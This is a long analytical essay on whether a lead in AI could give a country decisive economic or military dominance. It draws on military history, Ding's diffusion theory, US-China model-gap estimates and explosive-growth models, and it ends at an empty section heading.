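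Three days earlier, three federal bodies had jointly announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, but said that the public faced no immediate threat. In a separate notice, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both notices appear in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

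A finding like this skips most of the six steps. It needs no factory or exercises, and there is no new weapon for its victims to photograph from a satellite. The defenders must do slow work in the real world, replacing the cryptography in a great many systems. Anthropic and OpenAI expect replacing their own to take until the first half of 2027, even after moving the work up from several years out. A government that had made the discovery and kept quiet would have had even longer to exploit it, because nobody else would have known to start.

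Other features of the case make it less alarming. Two companies made such discoveries separately within a few months, which suggests that a third could do the same, and the joint statement points out that other countries have research laboratories too. Newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, already offered a defence. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had also described AI-assisted advances against two algorithms, though neither affected any system in use. A rival that read the post would have had four months' notice that AI was getting good at this kind of work.

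### Why the Gulf War was so one-sided

The political scientist Stephen Biddle disputes the usual lesson of the 1991 Gulf War, on which Aschenbrenner relies, that advanced technology explains the coalition's low losses. By his count in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the coalition lost fewer than one in every 3,000 people. If advanced tanks were the reason, units without them should have suffered more. But the US Marines fought mainly in 1960s tanks without thermal sights, and they lost fewer of these than the Army lost of its modern tanks. In exercises in the Mojave Desert, American units with the same modern tanks almost always lost to skilled opponents playing a Soviet-equipped force.

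Biddle argues that Iraqi mistakes let the technology work. Iraq's Republican Guard left its tanks on the surface behind piles of loose sand instead of digging them into the ground, as Western armies do. The piles showed the Americans where to aim and did not stop their shells. The Guard's forward observers also failed to warn the main force that an attack was coming, so many crews were in air-raid shelters when the first American tanks opened fire.

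He tested this with a detailed computer simulation of one battle, 73 Easting. Analysts at a defence research institute and the US Army reran the battle, correcting Iraqi mistakes in some runs and removing American technology in others.

| American technology | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Poor positions only | About 2 |
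| Thermal sights and control of the air | No warning only | 5 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Neither | Almost 50 |
| Control of the air only | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| Control of the air only | Poor positions only | 39 |
| Neither | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |

When the simulation corrected both Iraqi mistakes, the Americans lost more than 70 percent of their vehicles even with all their technology. American skill also mattered, because when the simulated American force arrived strung out, as a badly trained one might, it lost more than 25 vehicles instead of two, even though the Iraqis made both mistakes. Biddle concludes that new technology mainly widens the gap between armies that fight well and armies that don't, and that it changes little when two skilled armies meet. He allows that future weapons might work differently.

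The table also offers some support for Aschenbrenner. When the Americans had both advantages, either mistake alone was enough to ruin the defence. As the attacker's technology improves, the defender can survive fewer mistakes, and at some point even the best human army may make too many.

### Can a large enough gap overwhelm skill?

Alex Weisiger, who studies war at the University of Pennsylvania, has more recently warned that first-mover military gains from AGI would be real but easy to overstate. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger 2025), an essay for the university's Perry World House, he argues that opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist sometimes loses. Germany's defeat of France in 1940, for example, was a gamble that could have ended with the attackers cut off and surrounded. An AGI might pick the best gamble available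 and still lose. A new military AI might also have blind spots that an enemy could find, and even a very intelligent hacker would have trouble reaching a computer that is not connected to a network.

Speed also has limits. Both armies in Ukraine have answered drones with jamming and plain netting, and any system that gives one side an edge becomes the other side's first target. An army that relied on AI would therefore keep losing equipment, and Weisiger argues that its success would depend on how fast it could replace those losses.

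That last point helps the growth-dominance view, because an automated economy should be good at replacing equipment. In Biddle's worst run for the Americans, they lost almost 50 vehicles and destroyed about 30. An army with people inside its vehicles could not sustain such losses for long. But numbers might make up for a skilled defence if the vehicles were uncrewed. A country that could build them at ten times its opponent's rate could lose five for every three it destroyed, and its opponent would still run out first. Ferguson draws on current wars to make a similar case. A weapon without a crew can be smaller, cheaper and disposable, and he expects drone forces directed by AI in large data centres to favour major powers over small ones.

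AI might supply the skill too. Iraqi observers failed to raise the alarm, but software can raise it every time, and a country can copy its best AI pilot into every drone it builds. Weisiger mostly considers an AGI that makes better and faster decisions with weapons much like today's, so his essay leaves open what decades of additional research would do.

All this works best against a country without comparable AI. Aschenbrenner's examples pit superintelligence against "pre-superintelligence militaries", but China with AI a year behind America's would be harder to beat than Iraq was in 1991. It could use that AI to fortify its positions, keep watch and find ways to surprise its attacker. Weisiger expects advanced AI to make well-supplied defences even harder to attack. A lead of a year or two would therefore probably be decisive against such an opponent only if the leader had also automated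 much of the physical work and could field new weapons in months rather than years.

The leader in AI may also be short of factories. Ferguson believes that the United States, despite having the world's most advanced AI industry, lost a war with Iran in 2026 that it should have won, because it had too few AI-enabled drones and too few defences against them. In December 2025 the Pentagon planned to raise production of military drones to 300,000 by 2027, about a twentieth of what Ukraine makes. Ferguson expects Chinese manufacturers to build 8 to 15 million drones in 2026.

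## The case that leads in technology spread and fade

The growth-dominance view assumes that the country with the best AI will gain the most from it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks earlier technological revolutions give that assumption little support. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that some great powers gained more than others from the same inventions because they used those inventions more widely, whether or not they had them first.

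Ding argues against the leading-sector theory, an older account of how great powers rise. In that theory, a new technology creates a few fast-growing industries, and the country that dominates them early earns monopoly profits that put its whole economy ahead of its rivals. Ding thinks most of the gains from a general-purpose technology come decades after its invention, when any early monopoly has usually gone. Over that time, a country that gets the technology into its small factories and shops can gain far more than one that only makes the best equipment.

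A technology needs many skilled people to come into wide use, though they don't have to be brilliant engineers. A machine shop in a provincial town needs someone who can choose a new machine, install it, repair it and reorganise the work around it. Ding calls the colleges, training schemes and professional standards that produce such people "skill infrastructure", and he thinks it explains why countries with access to the same technology adopt it at different speeds. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, concludes that no single country can monopolise a technology like AI, and that governments should focus on spreading it.

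### German chemists and American machine shops

Early control of new industries did not determine which country replaced Britain as the most productive large economy. In the decades before 1914, Germany excelled at the main new industries, chemicals and electrical equipment. Its companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes, and its universities trained the best chemists. But it was the United States that overtook Britain, as estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison show.

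| Output per person, as a percentage of Britain's | 1870 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 77 | 108 |
| Germany | 58 | 74 |

Ding traces the American advantage to machine tools. A milling machine or turret lathe could cut the same metal part thousands of times, accurately enough that workers could assemble the product without filing each piece by hand. American gunmakers used this method early, and makers of sewing machines, bicycles and cars later adopted it because they also had to shape metal precisely. Electricity came too late to explain America's rise. In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories.

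In the United States, the land-grant colleges, which Congress began to support in 1862, and a growing number of technical institutes trained many mechanical engineers. Engineers' associations also agreed on standard sizes for screws and other parts, so someone trained in one factory could be useful in the next. Germany was strong in research, and its scientists were at least as good as America's, but Ding finds that it was slower to spread and standardise this everyday kind of engineering.

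America had other advantages, including a huge home market, plentiful coal and ore, and expensive labour that gave employers a reason to buy machines, so it is hard to say how much of its lead came from the colleges. Germany also did better than a simple contest between the two theories would suggest. It gained on Britain in output per person, and because it had more people, its total output was slightly larger than Britain's by 1913. Total output might matter more than productivity to a general who needs shells and railways.

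### Japan and the computer

Ding's later case follows the same pattern. By the end of the 1980s, Japanese companies sold about half of the world's semiconductors and dominated memory chips and consumer electronics. Many Americans expected Japan to become the world's leading economic power. It never did, and in the second half of the 1990s American productivity growth sped up while Japan's economy stagnated.

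Ding again points to use, noting that offices, banks and shops took up computers faster in America than in Japan. Much of the speed-up in American growth came from industries that bought computers, such as retail and wholesale, as well as those that made them. American universities set up computer science departments early and trained far more programmers. Japanese universities moved more slowly, and large companies often trained staff in their own methods, which were less useful elsewhere.

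Japan also suffered a crash in share and property prices after 1989, then a decade of bad bank loans and an ageing workforce, so computers can explain only part of the difference. Ding's third history, Britain in the Industrial Revolution, does not settle how much skills mattered either. He therefore also compares countries statistically and finds that those with stronger software engineering training tended to adopt computers faster.

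In an interview with The Wire China, Ding argues that the United States is better than China at spreading important technologies. He expects this strength to help the United States with AI because its computer scientists and AI specialists work in more parts of the economy, while Beijing concentrates on leading sectors. He acknowledges that such forecasts are speculative. They also depend on AI behaving like earlier general-purpose technologies.

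The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece from autumn 2026, accepts his premise but reaches the opposite conclusion about who is ahead. It argues that China is probably spreading AI through its industries faster, citing China's 54 percent share of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. Both views could be right, because installing robots in a car plant takes different skills from rewriting a small firm's accounting software.

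### Why AI should leak

The case for diffusion seems even stronger for AI than for machine tools. Latecomers avoid the cost of the leader's failed experiments, and they can train on the answers of the leader's models, a practice called distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company filings, job notices and government documents, and found American models being used in increasingly sophisticated ways to train Chinese rivals.

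Companies also give the technology away for business reasons. Some release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. According to The Cipher Brief, Alibaba released its Qwen models this way to attract customers to its cloud service, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did the same to attract researchers.

Learning to use AI well takes time, and having the best models doesn't automatically give a country an advantage in it. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many put one large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came only after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. A company that adds a chatbot without reorganizing its work may be at the same early stage.

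### DeepSeek, January 2025

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. OpenAI had released the first version of a similar model, o1, four months earlier. DeepSeek worked under American export controls on advanced chips. It estimated that the computing for the final training run of V3, the model on which R1 was built, cost less than $6 million, excluding salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. A week after R1's release, the chip designer Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day.

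R1 came close to the best American models but did not quite match them. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score. R1 scored 139.3, between OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6, from September 2024) and its larger o1 (142.7, from December). The best models were improving by about 14 points a year, so R1 was around three months of progress behind o1.

The small amount of computing power it used was more surprising. Epoch AI estimates that R1's training took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The following month, the American company xAI released Grok 3, which it had trained using nearly 90 times as many operations. The version that Epoch tested scored 138.7, slightly below R1. The comparison somewhat favors DeepSeek, since that version of Grok 3 did not reason at length before answering. Even so, a good method had made up for a very large shortage of chips. DeepSeek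 then published the method and the weights, so American companies could use them too.

### How far behind is China?

Almost two years later, Chinese companies are still behind, but estimates of the gap differ widely. Epoch AI finds that every model that held the top score between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), also from Epoch, estimates that open-weight models are four months behind the best closed models, up from three months in October 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran its own tests for NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

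Other estimates measure the gap in performance. Caixin Global (2026) reports the estimate in Stanford University's annual AI Index. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, reports that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent, down from 9 percent a month earlier. The most recent estimate comes from *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily.

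| Source | Comparison | Period or date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and best Chinese models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best closed and best open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| NIST | The frontier and DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Caixin Global | Top American and Chinese models | April 2026 | 2.7 percent |
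| *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* | American and Chinese models | June 2026 | 6 percent |
| China Daily | Top American and Chinese models | October 2026 | About 3 percent |

Part of the disagreement comes from how the lag is calculated. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that scores rise in jumps as new models are released, so a follower rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier leader. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, between those of GPT-5, from August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro, from November. K2.6 was therefore more than eight months behind counting from GPT-5, or five counting from Gemini. The margin of error on its score runs from below GPT-5 to above GPT-5.5, which came out three days after K2.6. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each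 country's models and measure the distance between the lines.

Percentages have a worse problem, because they depend on how hard the tests are. If both countries' models can answer nearly all the questions, the gap has to be small. When Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported analysts' view that it could narrow the American lead to weeks. Three days later, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The best Chinese model did about as badly relative to the American ones on the complete physics projects described earlier. A strategist who worries about weapons should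 probably give these harder tests more weight than the general rankings.

Public tests also miss whatever companies don't release publicly. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations because of what the model could do in a cyberattack. A gap of four to eight months in general ability seems a fair estimate for the first half of 2026, with a larger gap on difficult work. The Cipher Brief's figure of two to three months looks too low.

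The gap may since have begun to widen. In November 2026, new American rules restricted Chinese companies' access to data centres abroad, while OpenAI and Anthropic made distillation harder. Together, these changes have delayed Chinese releases such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports.

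These delays don't show how much of the catching up China did on its own. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese companies achieve with domestic chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. A follower that relies on the leader in these ways can stay a few months behind for years and still fall back quickly once the leader cuts it off. But the leader has to be willing to cut it off, which would do some harm to the leader's own companies.

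### Leading in models, 24th in use

The United States makes the best models but does not have the highest share of people using them. Microsoft estimated that 16.3 percent of people in the countries it studied used generative AI in the second half of 2025, up from 15.1 percent in the first half. *AI's Economic Winners*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), reports that the United Arab Emirates and Singapore were near the top and the United States came 24th. The Emirates and Singapore had both invested heavily in fast internet and digital training. CFR concludes that a country's ability to deploy AI is fairly independent of its ability to develop it.

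That supports Ding on where to look, but counting users is a crude way to measure adoption. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts the same as an engineer who runs a team of AI agents all day. A European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, which CFR also describes, gives a better sense of how much firms use AI. It found that 27 percent did not use AI, 33 percent used it infrequently, and only 7 percent used it significantly. The obstacle firms named most often was a lack of AI skills, followed by getting AI to work with their existing systems, and Ding's theory would predict both.

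### If the AI does the adopting

Supporters of the growth-dominance view can accept nearly all of this and still draw a different conclusion. *Decisive Economic Advantage* grants that DeepSeek narrowed the gap in what models can do, but argues that the gaps in deployment and infrastructure remained. Suppose two countries have identical models, but one has ten times as many chips. That country can run ten times as many copies, and if each copy does a person's work, it gains ten times as many extra workers. A country with good AI might therefore be able to add mechanical engineers by buying equipment, which Germany could not do.

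Money for that equipment is very unevenly spread. CFR cites Stanford figures that put American private investment in AI at about $109 billion in 2024, nearly 12 times China's. Caixin Global reports an American total of $285.9 billion from the 2026 edition of the Stanford figures. The comparison leaves out state spending, which is large in China. CFR mentions an estimate of $900 billion over a decade for AI, quantum technology and biotechnology together.

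A more fundamental reply to Ding is that AI could remove the skills shortage his theory depends on. An AI agent may be able to study a firm's old systems, write the missing software connections and train the staff, whereas electric motors could not redesign a factory and computers could not write their own accounting software. This would deal with the two obstacles that European firms named most often. Adoption might then take months in a firm that would once have needed a decade and a new generation of graduates.

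This reply has two weaknesses. First, some delays have little to do with skill. The Cipher Brief notes that the American military can take more than a year to certify a supplier and its model, and a more capable model does not shorten that unless officials change the procedure. Customers, courts and trade unions can be slow for good reasons too. Second, followers can also use AI to adopt the technology. If a Chinese or German firm can download a six-month-old model and have it reorganise the business, the shortage of skills disappears there as well. The advantage would then go to whoever had the most chips and electricity, and to whoever let AI make changes most freely, and neither has to be the country with the best model.

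The restrictions of November 2026 offer an early test. If Chinese companies fall a year or more behind by the end of 2027, much of what looked like diffusion was dependence on American chips and models, and a determined leader could stop the spread. Staying within about six months would favour Ding's side, especially if they do so with Chinese chips and on hard tests as well as easy ones.

Adoption will take longer to judge. If Ding is right, productivity should rise first where firms are well run and engineers are plentiful, including in countries with no leading AI company. The growth-dominance view would gain support if productivity jumped in firms that had bought AI agents but trained nobody, and if the country with the most computing power earned a growing share of the world's AI income and spent it on more chips. That could happen even if the best American and Chinese models remained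 only a few months apart.

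## How fast an automated economy could grow

The growth-dominance view depends mainly on how fast an economy could grow if it spent its income on ever more AI workers. Economists call growth explosive when it is about ten times faster than in today's rich countries, a threshold often set at 30 percent a year. At 30 percent, output doubles about every two years and eight months.

A standard equation for output helps to explain why extra workers matter so much:

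Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, and K is capital, such as machines and buildings. If a country doubles its capital but not its workforce, output rises by only 23 percent, because 2^0.3 is about 1.23. The next doubling costs twice as much and again adds 23 percent, so a rich country can't grow fast for long just by investing more. But if AI and robots can replace people, investment can double L as well as K. Output then doubles too, which gives the country twice as much to invest, so growth does not slow.

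Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculated that an economy with no technological progress would grow by more than 30 percent a year if an AI worker cost less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the country invests. From an estimate of how much computing the human brain does, and the chip prices of the time, they put the cost at about $15,000. At that cost, a country would need to invest 20 percent of its output, which is normal for Western countries. If the brain does ten times as much computing as estimated, the cost is $150,000 and the country would have to invest everything it produces. However, they expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, which would make up a tenfold difference in a little over eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots' bodies.

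Growth speeds up as technology improves, as in Roodman's example, even though discoveries get harder to make over time. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about 25 percent. A country that doubles its workers, machines and research therefore eventually produces about two and a half times as much, and its growth rate rises. Growth would stop accelerating only if a shortage, of land for example, meant that doubling workers and machines raised output by less than about 60 percent.

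Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed many growth models, find that automating production matters more than automating research, because machines that can build more machines would raise growth dramatically even if research weren't automated, and automating research alone might not. AI's impressive results in mathematics and physics are therefore weaker evidence for explosive growth than a robot that could build another robot would be. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

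### Tasks that AI cannot do

A hospital with free and perfect diagnostic software would still need people to turn patients in bed. As the software gets cheaper, nursing takes up a growing share of the hospital's budget, and the number of nurses limits how many patients it can treat. Economists call tasks like nursing weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes weak links.

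The effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. When it is below 1, every task is essential, and output stays finite even with an infinite amount of some tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate that if machines did certain tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where s is those tasks' current share of GDP and σ is the elasticity.

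| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from infinite software (2% of GDP) | Gain from infinite cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, at which unlimited cognitive work of every kind would raise output by less than 20 percent.

These gains look so small partly because the formula above assumes nobody changes jobs. If machines take over 90 percent of all tasks and the elasticity is 0.5, it gives a tenfold rise in output. When Erdil and Besiroglu let all the people and equipment move into the remaining tenth of tasks, output rises a hundredfold. Over a decade, that would be growth of 58 percent a year. They also think elasticities as low as 0.3 are implausible, although the studies they rely on measure substitution between labour and capital, not between tasks. But "infinite" is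 a generous assumption, since Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million human-level AI workers.

The weak-links argument has some historical support. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, yet growth did not speed up. They measured automation by querying ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic", so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

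They then simulate two futures. In the first, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in American business as a whole. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than they would have been with steady growth. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they outpace people by 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

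Explosive growth comes much sooner in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). In its model, progress in one field of research helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research but automation in other sectors reaches only 5 percent, the equations still go to infinity within six years. Weak links don't prevent this in the model if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. In Jones and Tonetti's first future, AI takes over tasks only a little faster than machines have since 1950. That historical pace is a reasonable guide if AI is one more kind of machine, but a poor one if AI agents can automate the next task by themselves.

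GDP may also be the wrong measure in a contest for power. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep doing for decades include teaching a kindergarten class, looking after a confused patient at night and rewiring an old building. Only the rewiring has much to do with heavy industry. A country could keep human kindergarten teachers and still automate mining, chip-making and robot assembly. Its stock of machines might then grow explosively while its GDP rose far more slowly.

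### Supervision, experiments, land, law and demand

Checking AI's work may be the last constraint on growth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI does 99 percent of the work, the 1 percent in which people oversee it will still hold back growth. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that unreliable AI could prevent explosive growth if people had to keep doing a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity were about a third. A government in a race could check less, but it would risk building many factories that don't do what it wants.

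Research has physical bottlenecks, such as the slow steps in developing a weapon. In a model by the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), the speed-up in any field depends on how many of its research tasks AI performs, how productive AI is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. The same AI could therefore speed up software design a great deal and cancer treatment much less.

Land and energy are more distant limits. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, towns and cities cover about 1.5 percent of the Earth's habitable land, and the planet receives roughly a thousand times as much energy from the Sun as people use. Output could therefore grow at least a hundredfold, even if nobody learns to use land or energy more efficiently. At 30 percent a year, that would take about 18 years. These limits would eventually end explosive growth, but one country could pull far ahead first. The speed at which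 things can be built is a more immediate limit. China's economy grew about 10 percent a year during its boom, and about 15 percent at best, so explosive growth would need twice the best rate on record.

Governments could slow this growth by restricting what AI may do. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that governments could keep it slow for decades, because the restrictions would have to hold almost everywhere and every country would gain by breaking them. They expect restrictions to work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. If only some countries restrict AI, regulation affects which countries grow fastest more than whether any country grows fast.

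Demand could also limit growth if people prefer goods and services from other people or have enough already. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that raising everyone to the living standards of the richest would take many times today's output. Weak consumer demand matters even less for a country that wants power, because its government can always order more factories, ships and drones.

### Robots that build robots

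Davidson and Hadshar (2025) try to estimate how fast physical production could grow once AI can do all cognitive work. They call their paper, *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note, and they divide this growth into three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. It could follow each worker through a phone's camera and microphone and give advice during the job. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to cause a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold. They multiply three guesses: a factor of two from bringing ordinary workers closer to the level of the best, three from running firms as well as the top firms, and two from office workers taking manual jobs after AI replaces them. The result seems optimistic, because a car plant can't make ten times as many cars without ten times as much steel, and better instructions can increase a blast furnace's output only to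 a limited extent.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and automated factories build more robots and more factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the speed of the first doubling in two ways. In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If they had produced only more buildings and equipment, they could have doubled their stock in about two years. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less. The second estimate assumes a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. New factories take longer than that to build, which raises the estimate to about a year.

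Both estimates are shaky. The first leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that factories depend on, and the note's appendix at one point gives "a few years" for the first doubling instead. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, but people built those robots, and only as many as factory owners wanted to buy, so an automated economy might double them faster. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in about two years when demand was strong. A one-year doubling would be faster still and would have to include all the machines that make the machines.

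Later doublings should take less time, because manufacturers learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it. When robots cost half as much to make, the same effort produces twice as many, and their growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar expect, based on related industries, that the number of robots will double one to five times before their cost halves.

Suppose a country wants a thousand times as many robots as it has now, which takes ten doublings, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, the three after that take three months each, and the last takes about six weeks, for a total of 5.4 years. The table compares this with other rates of learning, and with a first doubling as slow as the most recent one.

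| Growth rate doubles | Years to a thousandfold increase, if the first doubling takes 1 year | If the first doubling takes 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 60 |
| After every 5 doublings | 7.5 | 45 |
| After every 3 doublings | 5.4 | 32 |
| After every doubling | 2 | 12 |

The differences greatly affect how far behind a rival is if it follows the same path one year later. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the rival has only about a nineteenth as many robots as the leader when the leader reaches a thousandfold increase. Without acceleration, it would have half as many.

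The third stage would bring machines too small to see, which can copy themselves faster because small things take less time to build. Davidson and Hadshar point out that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so fairly complex things can already copy themselves quickly. They also calculate that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 100 trillion humanoid robots, a billion times as many as factories had ever made, which leaves room for 30 doublings. But fruit flies don't have to build chip factories, and nobody knows how to make a tiny machine that could. The third stage is much more speculative than the second, and a country could become dominant without it.

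### Forecasts from 1 percent to 45 percent

In the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, the US Council of Economic Advisers collected economists' estimates of AI's effect on GDP. Daron Acemoglu of MIT gave the lowest, a gain of 0.9 to 1.6 percent over ten years. Goldman Sachs expects 7 percent over the same period, and the estimate in a paper for the Bank for International Settlements is 20 to 45 percent. Even a 45 percent gain over ten years would add less than 4 percentage points to annual growth, which is far from explosive.

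All these estimates assume that AI replaces only part of human labour. The Council also cites an older model by the economist Robin Hanson in which AI can do every human task and the economy grows by 45 percent a year. Much of the difference between the forecasts therefore comes from what each economist assumes AI will be able to do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* explains that Acemoglu's figure is low because he expects AI to struggle with tasks that depend heavily on context and have no clear measure of success.

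RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) models growth from 2025 to 2045 in two scenarios. In the first, AI only helps human workers and researchers. In the second, AI agents also work and do research on their own, so labour in the production function becomes the number of people plus the number of agents weighted by their productivity. Across 1,000 simulations, growth averaged 2.0 percent a year with assistive AI and 5.8 percent with autonomous agents. By 2045 the economy with agents was about 3.6 times as large on average.

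A few runs with explosive growth raise those averages. The median growth rate with agents was 4.6 percent, and after 20 years at that rate the economy would be only about 1.7 times as large as the one with assistive AI. The results depended most on how many agents a given amount of computing can run, an assumption that Sytsma varied by a factor of 1,000 and calls highly speculative. The model also assumes that the agents are safe and that nobody resists the change. It is more useful for identifying which assumptions matter than for predicting growth.

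### What the boom has done so far

Most of AI's measurable effect on the American economy up to late 2026 came from spending on data centres. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) reports that this spending had reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. It exceeded the earlier trend by about 1.3 percent of GDP, but most of the extra money bought foreign equipment, which adds nothing to American output. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy and found that the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Including the stock market boom, which makes shareholders feel richer and spend more, raised the figure to about 0.6 percent.

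A year earlier, Furman had calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of recorded American growth in the first half of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). This does not mean that growth would have been 92 percent lower without the boom. Furman said at the time that lower interest rates and electricity prices might have made up about half of the lost growth. The Council of Economic Advisers used a similar investment figure to suggest that the lowest forecasts of AI's effect were already wrong. This argument is weak because the figure measures spending on data centres, while Acemoglu was mainly trying to estimate productivity gains.

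Furman found the signs of improvement in productivity "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), also judges AI's effect to be small so far and says the recent pickup in productivity probably began for other reasons. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, separates two measures. Output per hour of work grew by about 2.5 percent in the year to early 2026. Total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces with a given amount of labour and equipment, grew by 0.07 percent after adjustment for how intensively firms used both.

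### Why the data cannot decide yet

Sceptics would expect weak productivity figures, but the early years of a transformation might also produce them. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025) reports that the main change since 2023 is that workers have more equipment, which is how earlier general-purpose technologies began. Firms also spend heavily on retraining staff and reorganising their work around AI. Statisticians count much of this as a cost instead of an investment, so measured productivity can stagnate or fall before it rises.

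The models predict similar growth in the early years. In one of three versions of Jones and Tonetti's slower future, machines eventually do every task and growth explodes. In another, people always keep 3 percent of tasks and growth eventually falls towards 0.5 percent a year. The paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Their faster future should be easier to test because it starts with growth of 4.2 percent a year. Total factor productivity has barely moved, which gives no sign of that faster future.

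An industrial explosion would be just as hard to see in GDP at first. If the world had 100,000 humanoid robots and doubled them every year, it would have 3.2 million after five years, fewer than the ordinary industrial robots already in use. After 15 years it would have more than three billion. Long before then, factory records would show how many months a robot takes to earn back its cost and how much of the work of building robots still needs people.

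## When a lead widens and when it closes

Even very fast growth makes a country dominant only if its rival can't keep up. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (RAND, February 2026), Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American research organisation RAND, combines the forces that widen a lead and those that close it in one set of equations. He calls an advantage decisive only when feedback keeps widening it beyond the follower's power to respond. Whether a lead is growing therefore matters more than its size, since a large lead can shrink and a small one can grow into dominance.

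### Four gaps and how they change

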